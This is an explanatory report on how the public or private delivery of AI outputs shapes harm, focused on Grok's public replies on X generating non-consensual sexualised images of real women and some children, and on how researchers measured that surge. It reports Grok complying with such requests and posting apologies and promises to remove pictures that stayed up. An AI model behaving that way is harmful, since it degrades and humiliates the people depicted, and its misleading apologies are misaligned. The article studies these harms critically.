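# Public or Private by Default: How the Visibility of AI Outputs Changes Harm and Legal Liability

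## Where a model's output can appear

A generative AI model produces text, images or video in response to a request. Most people use one through a private chat service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where only they see the answer. But on X, called Twitter until 2023, a user can write "@grok" in a post, and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies from its own account in the same conversation, where anyone can read it.

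The answer might be worded identically in both places, but its *output visibility* differs. Output visibility means who can see an output without any further act by the *requester*, the person who asked for it. Under *private return*, the output goes only to the requester, who must act again to show it to anyone else. A service that *publishes by default* posts outputs to an audience unless someone prevents it. A *public reply* is an answer, like Grok's, that the system posts from its own account into a thread others can read.

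Where an output appears matters most to the *target*, the real person it describes or depicts, who may have had no part in the exchange. A false accusation shown to a single user can mislead only that user, but in a thread it can reach the target's neighbours and employer. In several areas of law, liability depends on whether the accusation reached other people and who caused it to.

### From request to reader

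Suppose a user of X sees a photograph of a flooded airport and doubts that it is real. The user types a question, and the service may attach other material to the prompt, such as the post above it. X also lets Grok search public posts and the web. The model then generates an answer. The service can filter before generation, by rejecting a request, or afterward, by inspecting the output. At delivery, the software around the model sends the output somewhere, and a person may then share it.

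Where a model's output appears is a product decision, and a company can change it without changing the model. xAI, for example, offers Grok through several outlets. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in a case that the Dutch anti-abuse foundation Offlimits brought against xAI and X, lists a standalone app, the website grok.com and the @grok account on X. The "Edit image with Grok" button on X takes users from any picture on the platform to the app or the website, where a "Share on X" button lets them post the result. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes both public and private delivery within X itself. Tagging @grok brings a public reply, while a button in the corner of the same post opens an explanation in a chat on the user's own screen.

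Rules can also differ by outlet. In January 2026, after users had used Grok to make non-consensual sexualised imagery (AI-made sexual or undressed depictions of real people, produced or shared without their consent), the companies limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. They also described input filters that reject certain kinds of request. The judge in the Amsterdam District Court noted that the tighter safeguards seemed to cover X and grok.com but not the standalone app, and could not see why.

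When a model returns its output privately, the requester reads it first and can discard an answer that is wrong, cruel or useless. Public delivery removes that chance, because when @grok replies, the requester sees the answer no sooner than everybody else does. The change is larger for images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older way to make and share a fake sexual picture: find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, then post it somewhere else. On X, the tool and often the photograph are already on the platform, and generating the image also posts it. The paper argues for checks that run before posting and consider the whole exchange, including pictures, because a request to change someone's outfit can look harmless on its own. The timing of these checks seems right, because if no person looks at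 the output before strangers do, only a filter can stop it from reaching them.

### The range of settings

Several arrangements fall between a closed chat and a public reply, and a setting's name is a poor guide to how much the requester must do before a stranger sees the output.

| Setting and example | What must happen before a stranger sees the output | Where the output sits | Who can take it down |
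|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat (ChatGPT) | The requester copies it out or makes a link | The requester's chat history | The requester |
| Unlisted link (ChatGPT) | The requester makes a link and sends it; a recipient may forward it | A page on chatgpt.com, anonymous by default | The requester, though saved copies survive |
| Searchable link (ChatGPT, 2025) | The requester makes a link and opts in to search | The same kind of page, plus search results | The requester; OpenAI has withdrawn the option |
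| Opt-in feed (Meta's Vibes) | The requester posts it | The requester's public profile and the feed | The requester, or a user who appears in it |
| Default gallery (Midjourney) | Nothing | Midjourney's Explore page | The requester can hide it, on the dearer plans |
| Public reply (@grok on X) | Nothing beyond the request | The @grok account, inside a thread | The company behind @grok; apparently also the requester, by deleting the request |

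A share link gives the requester less control than its obscure address suggests. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, anyone who has a link from a personal account can open it, and the requester cannot restrict it to named people or set an expiry date. The page shows a snapshot of the conversation, which excludes later messages until the requester updates the link. In business and school workspaces, only members of the same workspace can open the link, but the page can include later messages without an update. Deleting a link closes the page, but a recipient who has continued the conversation keeps a separate copy in their own account. If the conversation describes a third person, nobody notifies that person at any point.

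OpenAI does not intend search engines to index these pages. For a while in 2025, however, a requester could take an extra step and mark a shared conversation as discoverable, which extended its audience from people with the address to people who happened to search for the right words. AI Toolbox's *How to Share a ChatGPT Conversation Safely* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that conversations people had assumed were semi-private then appeared in Google results, and that OpenAI removed the option.

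The Meta AI app opened in April 2025 with a Discover feed of other users' prompts, conversations and images. These appeared only if the user chose to share them, as Meta stressed at the time, but many who shared seem not to have understood what they were doing. Meta has since dropped Discover. By August 2026 it was telling users that only they could see their prompts, and that the public part consisted of the "vibes", short AI-made videos, that they chose to post. The private and public sides have separate controls, so users may not realize that deleting all their chats and media doesn't delete their public vibes, which they have to remove separately. Meta also has a "Media that includes me" page, where users can delete other people's vibes in which they appear. On ChatGPT or X, someone who appears in another user's output has to report it and wait for the company to act.

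Midjourney, an image generator, calls itself an "open-by-default community", and its *Keeping Your Creations Private* warns that every image and video can appear on the site's Explore page. This includes pictures made in a private server or direct message on Discord, the chat service through which many people use the program. Stealth mode hides work on the website, but Midjourney's *Stealth Mode* explains that anything made in a public Discord channel stays visible there. A picture of a real person in the gallery appears among everyone else's pictures, and she is not notified or linked to it through her account, so it is less directed at her than a public reply would be.

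### How @grok replies work

Programs have long posted on social networks. In March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter, where it answered users in public. Within a day, users had steered it into racist posts, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft was testing Tay on another company's network, whereas Grok belongs to X, the platform it posts on. In March 2025, X began letting users question Grok by tagging it in posts, as Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported that month. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts from the last seven days of August 2025 that asked Grok for a reply. About 62% of such posts in their three months of data got one.

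Most requests to Grok come in the middle of an existing conversation. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 English-language interactions and found that half of the requests came deep in a thread, more than a third replied directly to the opening post, and only about 6% started a new conversation. Grok's answer therefore usually appears below other people's posts. It often concerns those posts too, because users asked for fact-checks of what someone had written or for help in an argument. The answer also appears on the Grok account's replies page, where any visitor can read its recent exchanges with other users. Fontana and colleagues collected two million conversations from that page over five weeks in early 2026. Grok had generated an image in about 2.5% of them, so most of what it posts is text.

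Anyone can view these replies, but most reach few people. After 48 hours the median reply had 20 views, against 39,304 for the median opening post, and 95% of replies had no reposts. This is partly because the request typically came almost eight hours after the opening post, when most readers had gone. The average reply had 147 views because a small number drew far larger audiences than the rest. These counts leave out the 15% of replies that the researchers could no longer retrieve after two days, whose view counts before then are unknown. The data are also from autumn 2025, before X users could have @grok edit pictures that others had posted.

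Whether the target finds out depends on how someone posts the request. X shows replies from strangers in the recipient's Notifications tab. If a woman posts a photograph of herself and a stranger replies and tags @grok, the request appears in her notifications, and Grok's output appears directly below the request in the thread. If the stranger instead uploads her photograph in a new post, X has no reason to send her a reply notification, and it can't send one if she has no account.

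Removing an output is awkward because it belongs to an account that neither the requester nor the target controls. When Mei and colleagues checked a number of vanished replies by hand, in most cases the post that prompted the reply was gone too. That suggests a requester can usually remove a reply by deleting the post that prompted it, although a spot check cannot establish who removed what, or in which order. According to X's developer documentation, the person who started the conversation can hide a reply from the main view, but readers can still open it by clicking "View hidden replies". A target who neither made the request nor started the conversation has neither option.

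In May 2026 Meta began testing a similar account, @meta.ai, on Threads, its rival to X, in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Users there can tag it for context on a post, a function that Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* likened to Grok's. They can mute the account or hide its replies, but as of late July they could not block it. In July Meta also gave Threads users everywhere a private chat with the same assistant. Meta said some users had wanted the context without holding the conversation in public, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026).

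### Why companies make outputs public

That explanation is a useful check on the companies' other statements, most of which present visibility as something users want. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the tagged account on Threads was meant to offer "a way to quickly gather context before jumping into the conversation". That is a reason to have an assistant within reach, but it doesn't explain why the replies are public, since the private chat provides the same context without posting anything. X's help page for Grok, as of June 2026, covered the chat that opens from an icon and gave no reason for the public replies.

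Some requesters clearly want an audience. Mei and colleagues found users who asked for Grok's opinion much as a news programme asks a guest expert, apparently for the benefit of others in the thread. One user made a running argument by having Grok list anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten names at a time, which would not have worked if the replies had been private.

The companies' reasons for feeds and galleries are easier to follow. People facing an empty prompt box often do not know what to ask for, and other people's results show them. Meta introduced Discover as a way to "see how other people are using AI to get things done", and invited users to reuse or remix a clever prompt. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) made the same case for video, with inspiration first and remixing second. Users can thus learn from each posted output and build on it. Posted outputs also give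 people a reason to come back, as do Meta's public profiles, which display counts of followers and "remixes inspired".

Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) reports that media generation in the app rose more than tenfold after Vibes launched in the United States. It gives no baseline, and the launch included new video tools as well as the feed, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the feed itself.

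Companies also make money by charging for privacy. Midjourney reserves Stealth mode for subscribers to its Pro and Mega plans. Lee explains in *Private & Public Images* that only paying members of Leonardo AI, another image generator, can generate images privately, and that turning the private setting off sends their images to the public feed. Images from cheaper accounts fill the public gallery, which advertises the product. The person requesting an image can decide whether to pay for privacy, but the person targeted by it has no say, and whether her picture is displayed depends on which plan a stranger has bought.

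## How public replies joined image-making to harassment on X

Before @grok, making and sharing a fake sexual picture took the four steps that Fontana and colleagues list: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere. Nudifiers, the apps and websites that digitally undress people in photographs, had existed for years, but Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) explained that most of them were on niche websites and Telegram channels and took some effort or money to use. Until the last step, only the maker had the picture. Some makers must have stopped there because they got bored, had second thoughts or never meant to share it, though nobody knows how many.

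A public reply combines the four steps in one post, with no private stage. Even a requester who only wants to look at the picture ends up distributing it.

### Inside the thread

Under the old sequence, a fake could sit on a forum for years without the target knowing. When the request is a reply to her own post, X notifies her. Replying to other people is also how most users summon Grok. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Replies made up 95.3% of them, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. These were mentions of every kind, and at least a quarter asked for an image, so the percentages describe how people use the account in general. (A later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026),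 calls all 50,000 image requests, which contradicts Bouchaud's own description.)

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, among hundreds of likes, she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to undress her. She told Reuters she had assumed it would not comply, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, saw many such pictures of herself in the comments on her own page, according to AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026).

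Requests can become more extreme as they accumulate. The first pictures of Dixon changed her hair or make-up, and later ones sexualised her body and pose. Grok did not comply with the most violent request. In a private chat, only the person who started it can escalate the requests, but in a public thread anyone can build on the last output. *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes how two strangers used Grok to alter a picture that Maddie, a student, had posted of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. The first had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second then had it replace the bikini with something more revealing.

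In a larger study, Fontana and colleagues found that three-quarters of the conversations they confirmed as abusive combined two or more of eleven kinds of edit. This is consistent with escalation, but a single request can ask for several edits at once, so we can't tell from this figure how many conversations grew worse over time.

Bouchaud found that when teenagers, most of them girls, posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests to Grok, other users added abusive requests in the comments. The report lists five under a single post, ranging from mockery to sexual abuse, and Grok complied with all of them. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a group that investigates online abuse, found dozens of near-identical requests that looked copied and pasted. More than half of its collection used similar or repeated wording, though some similarity was guaranteed because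 CIR had searched for particular keywords. CIR reads the repetition in requests about men as a sign of dogpiling, where many users gang up on one person. People plausibly learn what to ask for by seeing other users' requests, but nobody has measured how many requesters had seen someone else's request first.

Objecting in public sometimes brought more abuse. When Yukari protested on X, copycats asked Grok for more explicit pictures of her. An influencer who uses the name BBJess told Bloomberg the same thing had happened to her. Mikomi, a costume performer, posted a notice that she did not consent to Grok altering her photographs and tried blocking Grok's account, but she said neither worked. These accounts come from a few women who spoke to reporters, so they show that this happens but not how often.

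### From December to the first restriction

@grok had been replying in public since March 2025, and users were asking it to undress people well before the end of the year. Public replies alone therefore can't explain the surge.

In August 2025 xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) introduced a "Spicy Mode" on grok.com, which let users generate adult content, including nudity. That month The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, and other groups warned the company in a letter that it was a small step away from a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes. According to AI Forensics, requests to undress people through @grok kept increasing throughout December. The company opened image generation and editing to all users that month, according to a lawsuit Virginia later filed, which is covered in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Musk announced that users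 could use one click to edit images posted to X.

On 28 December the @grok account posted an apology for having generated sexualised images of two young girls. Such apologies are model outputs and do not commit the company to anything. Targets who argued with Grok in the comments often received similar apologies and a promise to remove the pictures, but in many cases the pictures stayed up.

Accounts differ slightly on when the surge began. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the explosion of interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

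The two dates can be reconciled. The Center counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January, and the Times counted 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. The difference suggests about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which would be most of the 311,762 that the Times counted for the nine days before Musk's picture. The totals are rounded and may rest on different data, but if they are comparable, the rise had begun before Musk joined in and grew several times larger afterward.

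By 2 January French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, and Musk was answering posts about the trend with laughing emojis. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which put the responsibility on requesters. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X then limited image generation through @grok to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January and most other sources to 9 January, possibly because of time zones.

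### What the January counts measured

Journalists and researchers were counting while all this went on, each in their own way.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images from @grok, requested by 8,500 users | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 public requests to put people in bikinis | Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with 7 |
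| Genevieve Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by @grok | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | 1,625 abusive requests, found by keyword | 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million images counted, 525,000 of them classified | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
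| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A random 20,000 out of 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of people of any age or sex |

The total number of images is probably the most reliable of these figures. Conger and colleagues took it from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. It was a fourteenfold rise on the previous nine days. Classifying the images was harder. The Times used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It ran the models on images from 1 to 7 January and called its estimate conservative.

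The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate, also used an AI classifier, with a reported F1 score of 95%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. The Center's definition matters more than chance error, which is under one percentage point on the 65% figure because 20,000 images were sampled at random. The Center counted any photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an invented woman in an ordinary swimsuit would count. This broad definition and the inclusion of men and children probably explain much of the gap between the Center's 65% and the Times's 41%.

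Neither estimate measures consent. The Center did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not separate edits of real people from pictures made from scratch, or tell whether a source photograph was already sexualised. Some requesters were also editing pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported in January that a sizable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult content creators, some of them AI-generated characters, who wanted some of the attention. One woman could also be the subject of dozens of pictures, so three million images could involve far fewer than three million targets.

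The Center's figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Scaling these up gives an estimate of about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud checked an equally large collection, ending on 1 January, by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the Center's 101 images were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post was gone, the image could still be opened from its direct address.

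The deepfake researcher Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. At that share, her count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour implies about 190,000 images of all kinds over the day, whereas the Times's total averages nearly 490,000 a day. Volume varied, but Oh was counting during the surge, so her data probably captured only part of the account's output. Even so, her hourly count for Grok far exceeded the average of 79 new undressing images an hour that she found on the other top five websites for such material. Later figures in Wired's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) suggest that 79 was the total for all five. Indicator wrongly gives her hourly figure of 6,700 as the figure for the whole day.

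Observers' counts depended heavily on their methods. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, reported about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, whereas Oh's rate a few days later was more than 110 a minute. Another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. CIR found 1,625 requests in one hour on 7 January, while Oh's figure for the same day was over 7,700 sexualised images an hour. CIR had to search by keyword because X limited access to data, so its collection is useful for studying the kinds of request people made but is a poor guide to how many there were. The men in it were more often targets of ridicule and ethnic caricature, and 66% of the requests about them were sexualised.

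Only Reuters checked public requests against Grok's answers almost as they appeared. Most of the requests in its ten-minute sample had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a researcher looking the next day would have missed them. A low count of successful requests might therefore mean only that the evidence was gone.

### Two million conversations after the restrictions

The most careful study, by Fontana and colleagues, covers a later and quieter period. In late 2025 they requested data from X under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X declined. They instead set up ten accounts that visited Grok's replies page at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and saved the twenty or so latest conversations on each visit. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them. The images in 1,436 of these had become inaccessible, which left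 50,041 conversations to analyse.

The researchers then used Qwen3.5, an open-weight AI model, to analyse the text of each conversation and compare the pictures, checking whether the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all analysable conversations. In 57 of these, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

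That last step is the study's only test of consent, and the researchers acknowledge that it is a proxy. Users may have permission from a woman they call "her", or may be lying when they call the person in a photograph "me". Only one person did the final review, because the team wanted to limit how many people saw disturbing material. When three team members had separately labelled the same 200 conversations, they agreed well but far from perfectly (a kappa of about 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They disagreed over whether a picture was intimate, and sometimes over whether it showed a real person.

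The true rate could well be higher than 3%. Nobody reviewed the 47,398 conversations that the model did not flag, except for a test sample of 100. The researchers infer from that sample that the model missed few cases. But if one in every hundred of the unflagged conversations was a missed case, that would add about 470 cases and bring the rate to 4%. The inaccessible images may also have been worse than average, since users or moderators had perhaps removed them because of what they showed. Even if all of them had been abusive, the rate would have stayed below 6%.

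The confirmed cases came from just 839 users, 4.2% of everyone in the data who had requested an image. Of these, 669 appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56.2% of the cases, including 20.3% from the nine most active users. Repeat offending is probably more common than these figures indicate, because the researchers collected only about 60,000 conversations a day. If Grok was still replying as often as when Mei and colleagues measured it in August 2025, that was around a tenth of its replies, so someone who made several abusive requests could easily appear in the data only once.

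Most requests were for edits to clothing. About 60% of confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for the removal of clothing or more nudity. Users also asked for costumes copied from a second picture (28%), props or visual effects (26%), and changes of pose or camera angle (20%). Less common requests concerned see-through materials, the shape of garments, enlarged body parts and facial expressions. Swimwear, which had typified the January surge, appeared in only 5% of conversations. X had by then barred the account from putting real people in bikinis. In January, Conger and colleagues had noticed that Grok would ignore such a request but still produce leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

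Most conversations (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of targets appeared to be women. The researchers sorted the targets by public role:

| Role of target | Share |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Others | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

These role labels are less reliable than the other results. The Qwen model assigned them, and it was right 52% of the time when the researchers checked 200 targets. People also found the task hard, since a photograph and a short profile often don't show whether a woman has a following. The researchers call their share of private individuals conservative because some people in other categories may be private. But the model could also have labelled small-time creators as private individuals. It seems safe to say that private people were a substantial minority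 of the targets. The celebrity targets were spread across many people. Musk was among the most frequent, and no one appeared in more than 28 conversations.

### Why the figures cannot be lined up

The Center's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the abuse had almost disappeared by spring. The Center counted pictures that showed a sexualised person, regardless of who had asked for them or why. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, an output that complied, and a human reviewer's confirmation. Many of the Center's three million images would fail that test, and nobody knows what share of January's images would have passed it. The later study also falls entirely after X's restrictions, with no earlier sample collected in the same way, so it cannot show whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

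Change over time is better measured by following one observer's data. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images it examined up to 1 January and in under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Oh's hourly count fell from over 7,700 on 7 January to over 1,500 once only subscribers could request images. Both point to a real, steep fall in the most visible kind of image. In the spring data, abuse continued at a lower level, accounting for a few percent of image conversations on most days and slightly over 6% on one day.

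The counts also give every picture equal weight, whether nobody opened it or it spread widely. Most of Grok's replies reach very few people, but Wired found one with more than 700,000 views. A user with over 180,000 followers had asked Grok to remove the headscarves of three Muslim women and dress them in revealing outfits. Other similar edits only removed a woman's hijab. That is humiliating for a woman who wears one for religious reasons, but a classifier built to detect underwear or nudity would miss it.

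### What people made in private

All of these measurements come from posts on X, so they leave out what people generated in the Grok app, on grok.com or in the private chat within X. There are signs that this was a considerable amount. The January limits on @grok did not apply there, and Wired reported that users could still make far more graphic material than the public account produced. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it selected those conversations, so we can't use them to estimate how common such content is in private use.

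Without such a rate, nobody can say how much of January's abuse was added by public replies and how much moved there from private tools. Some of it was surely new, because one-click editing, the lack of a fee and Musk's own example brought in people who would never have looked for a nudifier. But those changes all arrived within a few weeks, on an account that was already public, so no count can separate their effects. Some people who made such pictures would have preferred to keep the practice private. Indicator, citing reporting by 404 Media, quotes a Telegram user who complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts, which would ruin it for everyone, and that they should do it in private groups.

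## What an audience adds for harassers and for targets

People make fake sexual pictures with private tools too, so the case against public replies is that an audience adds to the harm. Some people want to humiliate others in front of witnesses, and a tool that posts its pictures in public should attract requests from them that a private tool would not. The same picture should also hurt its target more once other people have seen it.

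DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, made a version of this argument in January. They observed that users could have Grok post a sexual picture directly in a target's replies, which made each notification a new instance of harassment. They also feared that open display and easy resharing would make the practice seem normal. They did not measure either effect. Other research supports the point about targets better than the point about attracting harassers, and nearly all of it concerns classrooms, group chats and websites where no AI system was replying to anyone.

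### Humiliation and its witnesses

In *The Humiliation Dynamic* (1991), the psychologist Donald Klein described humiliation as involving three parties: a humiliator, the person degraded, and witnesses who see it happen and understand it as degrading. Klein distinguished humiliation from shame by noting that people tend to believe they deserve their shame but not their humiliation. The witnesses matter because the target loses standing in their eyes. Other psychologists do not consider witnesses necessary, since a person can feel humiliated when alone with someone insulting them, or by imagining what others would think.

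When a stranger replies to a woman's photograph and asks Grok to undress her in it, the requester, the target and the readers are all in the same thread. If he makes the same picture in a private chat, there are no witnesses and she may never hear of it. He has still used her likeness in a way she would object to, but he has not humiliated her in Klein's sense, which requires witnesses, unless someone shares the picture.

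A requester who is only curious what Grok will do can humiliate a woman as thoroughly as one who hates her, because the reply appears under her post either way. A public default could therefore cause a great deal of humiliation even if hardly anyone intended it. It may also attract harassers, depending on what they want.

### What perpetrators say they wanted

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed accounts, based on interviews with 25 adults in Australia in June 2024. Ten had made and shared sexual deepfakes of other people without consent, and 15 were targets of such images or of threats to make or share them.

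Some perpetrators did want to hurt someone, but this motive came up only where a relationship had gone wrong or a person had turned down a romantic advance. In two cases, the man picked an audience whose opinion mattered to the woman. After his relationship with a coworker ended, a man called Jesse in the study sent edited pictures of her to WhatsApp groups at work and to another that included her adult daughter. Stella, one of the targets, said her former partner had wanted to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him.

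Others wanted their friends' approval. Luca made fake sexual pictures and videos of male friends for stag parties, and had images printed on T-shirts. Idris made imagery of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Louis enjoyed the admiration of friends who asked how he had done it. Several people did it out of curiosity about the technology, and Nova described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create such a thing. Money came up only in the targets' interviews, where four people described something close to blackmail.

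Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but surveys give a rough idea. *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing* (Nygård, Nysæter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 studies of people who had shared intimate images without consent, six of which covered motives. Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI-made images. According to a news summary of that survey, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), 3.2% of respondents, or about 230 people, had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. With so few people, the share citing each motive is approximate at best.

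| Reason | Sharing intimate images: range across the studies in Nygård and colleagues | Sexual deepfakes: the survey in Hedrih | Who has to see the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement or a joke | 22–62% | The most common reason for sharing | Usually the perpetrator's friends |
| Showing off | 5–44% | A leading reason for creating | People the perpetrator wants to impress |
| Carelessness | 2–48% | No figure | Nobody in particular |
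| Harming the target | 1–7% (malice, spite or revenge) | 22% of creators and 26% of sharers (destroying a reputation) | People who know the target |
| Sexual reasons | 2–7% | No figure | Nobody else |
| Trying out the technology | No figure | A leading reason for creating | Nobody else |
| Money | No figure | 12% of creators and 20% of sharers | Nobody else, if a threat is enough |

The last column is an inference from each motive, since the surveys had no question about what would have happened without an audience.

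Relatively few people admit to wanting to harm the target, although the two sources disagree about how few. The gap may come from the wording of the questions or the people surveyed. It may also reflect a real difference between forwarding a photograph you received and making the effort to fake one.

All these figures depend on perpetrators describing themselves honestly. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, interviewed 16 adult perpetrators and 12 frontline workers, such as psychologists and police, for *Image-based abuse perp motivations*. The perpetrators showed little remorse, played down what they had done and tended to blame the victim. It is easier to tell a researcher that the abuse was a joke than to admit wanting to ruin someone, so the share who meant harm is probably higher than the survey figures.

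Joking and humiliation also overlap. When Luca's friends laughed at a fake video of one of the group having sex with a man, there was a humiliator, a target and witnesses, and the laughter depended on the target looking ridiculous. Flynn and colleagues describe this as "humorous" humiliation. Humiliation is a minority motive if we count only people who set out to cause harm, but it is much more common if we count everyone whose enjoyment depended on others seeing the target degraded, though no survey has produced a figure for this broader count.

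A Spanish survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 found a similar mixture of motives among those who had committed some form of sexual abuse using technology (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026, *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*). One group of motives was social, and combined seeking attention, trolling and flirting. The other was carelessness, such as not thinking about the consequences. However, the analysis could not have found sexual pleasure as a motive, because respondents rated only five statements and none mentioned it.

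### Whether they needed a public audience

Surveys of people who share images are biased for this purpose because they leave out anyone who kept the pictures private. *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, by Powell, Scott and colleagues, reports a survey that asked about creating and sharing separately. Of 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, 967 (15.8%) had taken or created a sexual image of someone without consent, and 648 (10.6%) had distributed one. Even if all 648 distributors had also made images, 319 people, a third of the makers, had never distributed any. The question covered secret photographs as well as fakes, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Still, the results suggest that a sizable group wants the pictures without an audience.

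By contrast, all ten perpetrators in the Australian interviews had shared what they made. Flynn and colleagues take this as a sign that the perpetrators wanted more than to satisfy their curiosity. That seems fair for these ten, but they volunteered to be interviewed about deepfake abuse, and someone who had made one picture and told nobody might well not have volunteered.

Those who did share the images mostly chose small audiences. They sent them to the target, the target's friends and family, or their own friends, usually through private messages and group chats. One man who had shared images in WhatsApp groups of up to 50 people said he was also tempted to post them on pornography sites to damage his former partner's career, but he did not. Another, Deon, belonged to an online group in which as many as 20 people edited and passed around pictures of a member's former girlfriend. She had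 sold the originals on OnlyFans, a subscription site, and the group considered her "fair game".

Someone who wants to impress his friends doesn't need a public reply, because he can generate a picture privately and share it in the group chat, where his friends will see it and the target probably won't. A stranger can't send the picture to the target's family WhatsApp group, but he can use @grok to reach her and her followers by replying to her post. We should therefore expect public replies to appeal most to trolls and attention-seekers, and less to former partners, who have other ways to reach people she knows. This is a guess based on motives, which nobody has checked against the people who make the requests.

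The perpetrators surveyed may also be rather different from Grok's users. In Umbach's survey, they most often targeted current or former sexual partners, and among those who shared images, 56% had shared images of men and 41% images of women. On X, most targets appeared to be women, and many were celebrities or content creators whom the requester had probably never met. Someone who fakes a picture of a friend for a stag party may say he did it for fun, and so may someone who replies to a stranger's photo by asking Grok to undress her, but the second man has no friendship with the target to limit how far he goes.

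An audience could also discourage some people, because a public request shows the account that made it, and a user posting under his own name might prefer to ask in private. But many accounts on X do not carry a real name, and in two studies of online communities that Nygård and colleagues reviewed, anonymity seemed to make members feel that nothing would happen to them. Requesters may also feel less responsible when the picture comes from Grok's account. Perpetrators in the Australian interviews often remarked on how easy the tools had made it, which Flynn and colleagues interpret as a way of shifting the blame. On X, the requester can also say that he only asked and that Grok posted the picture.

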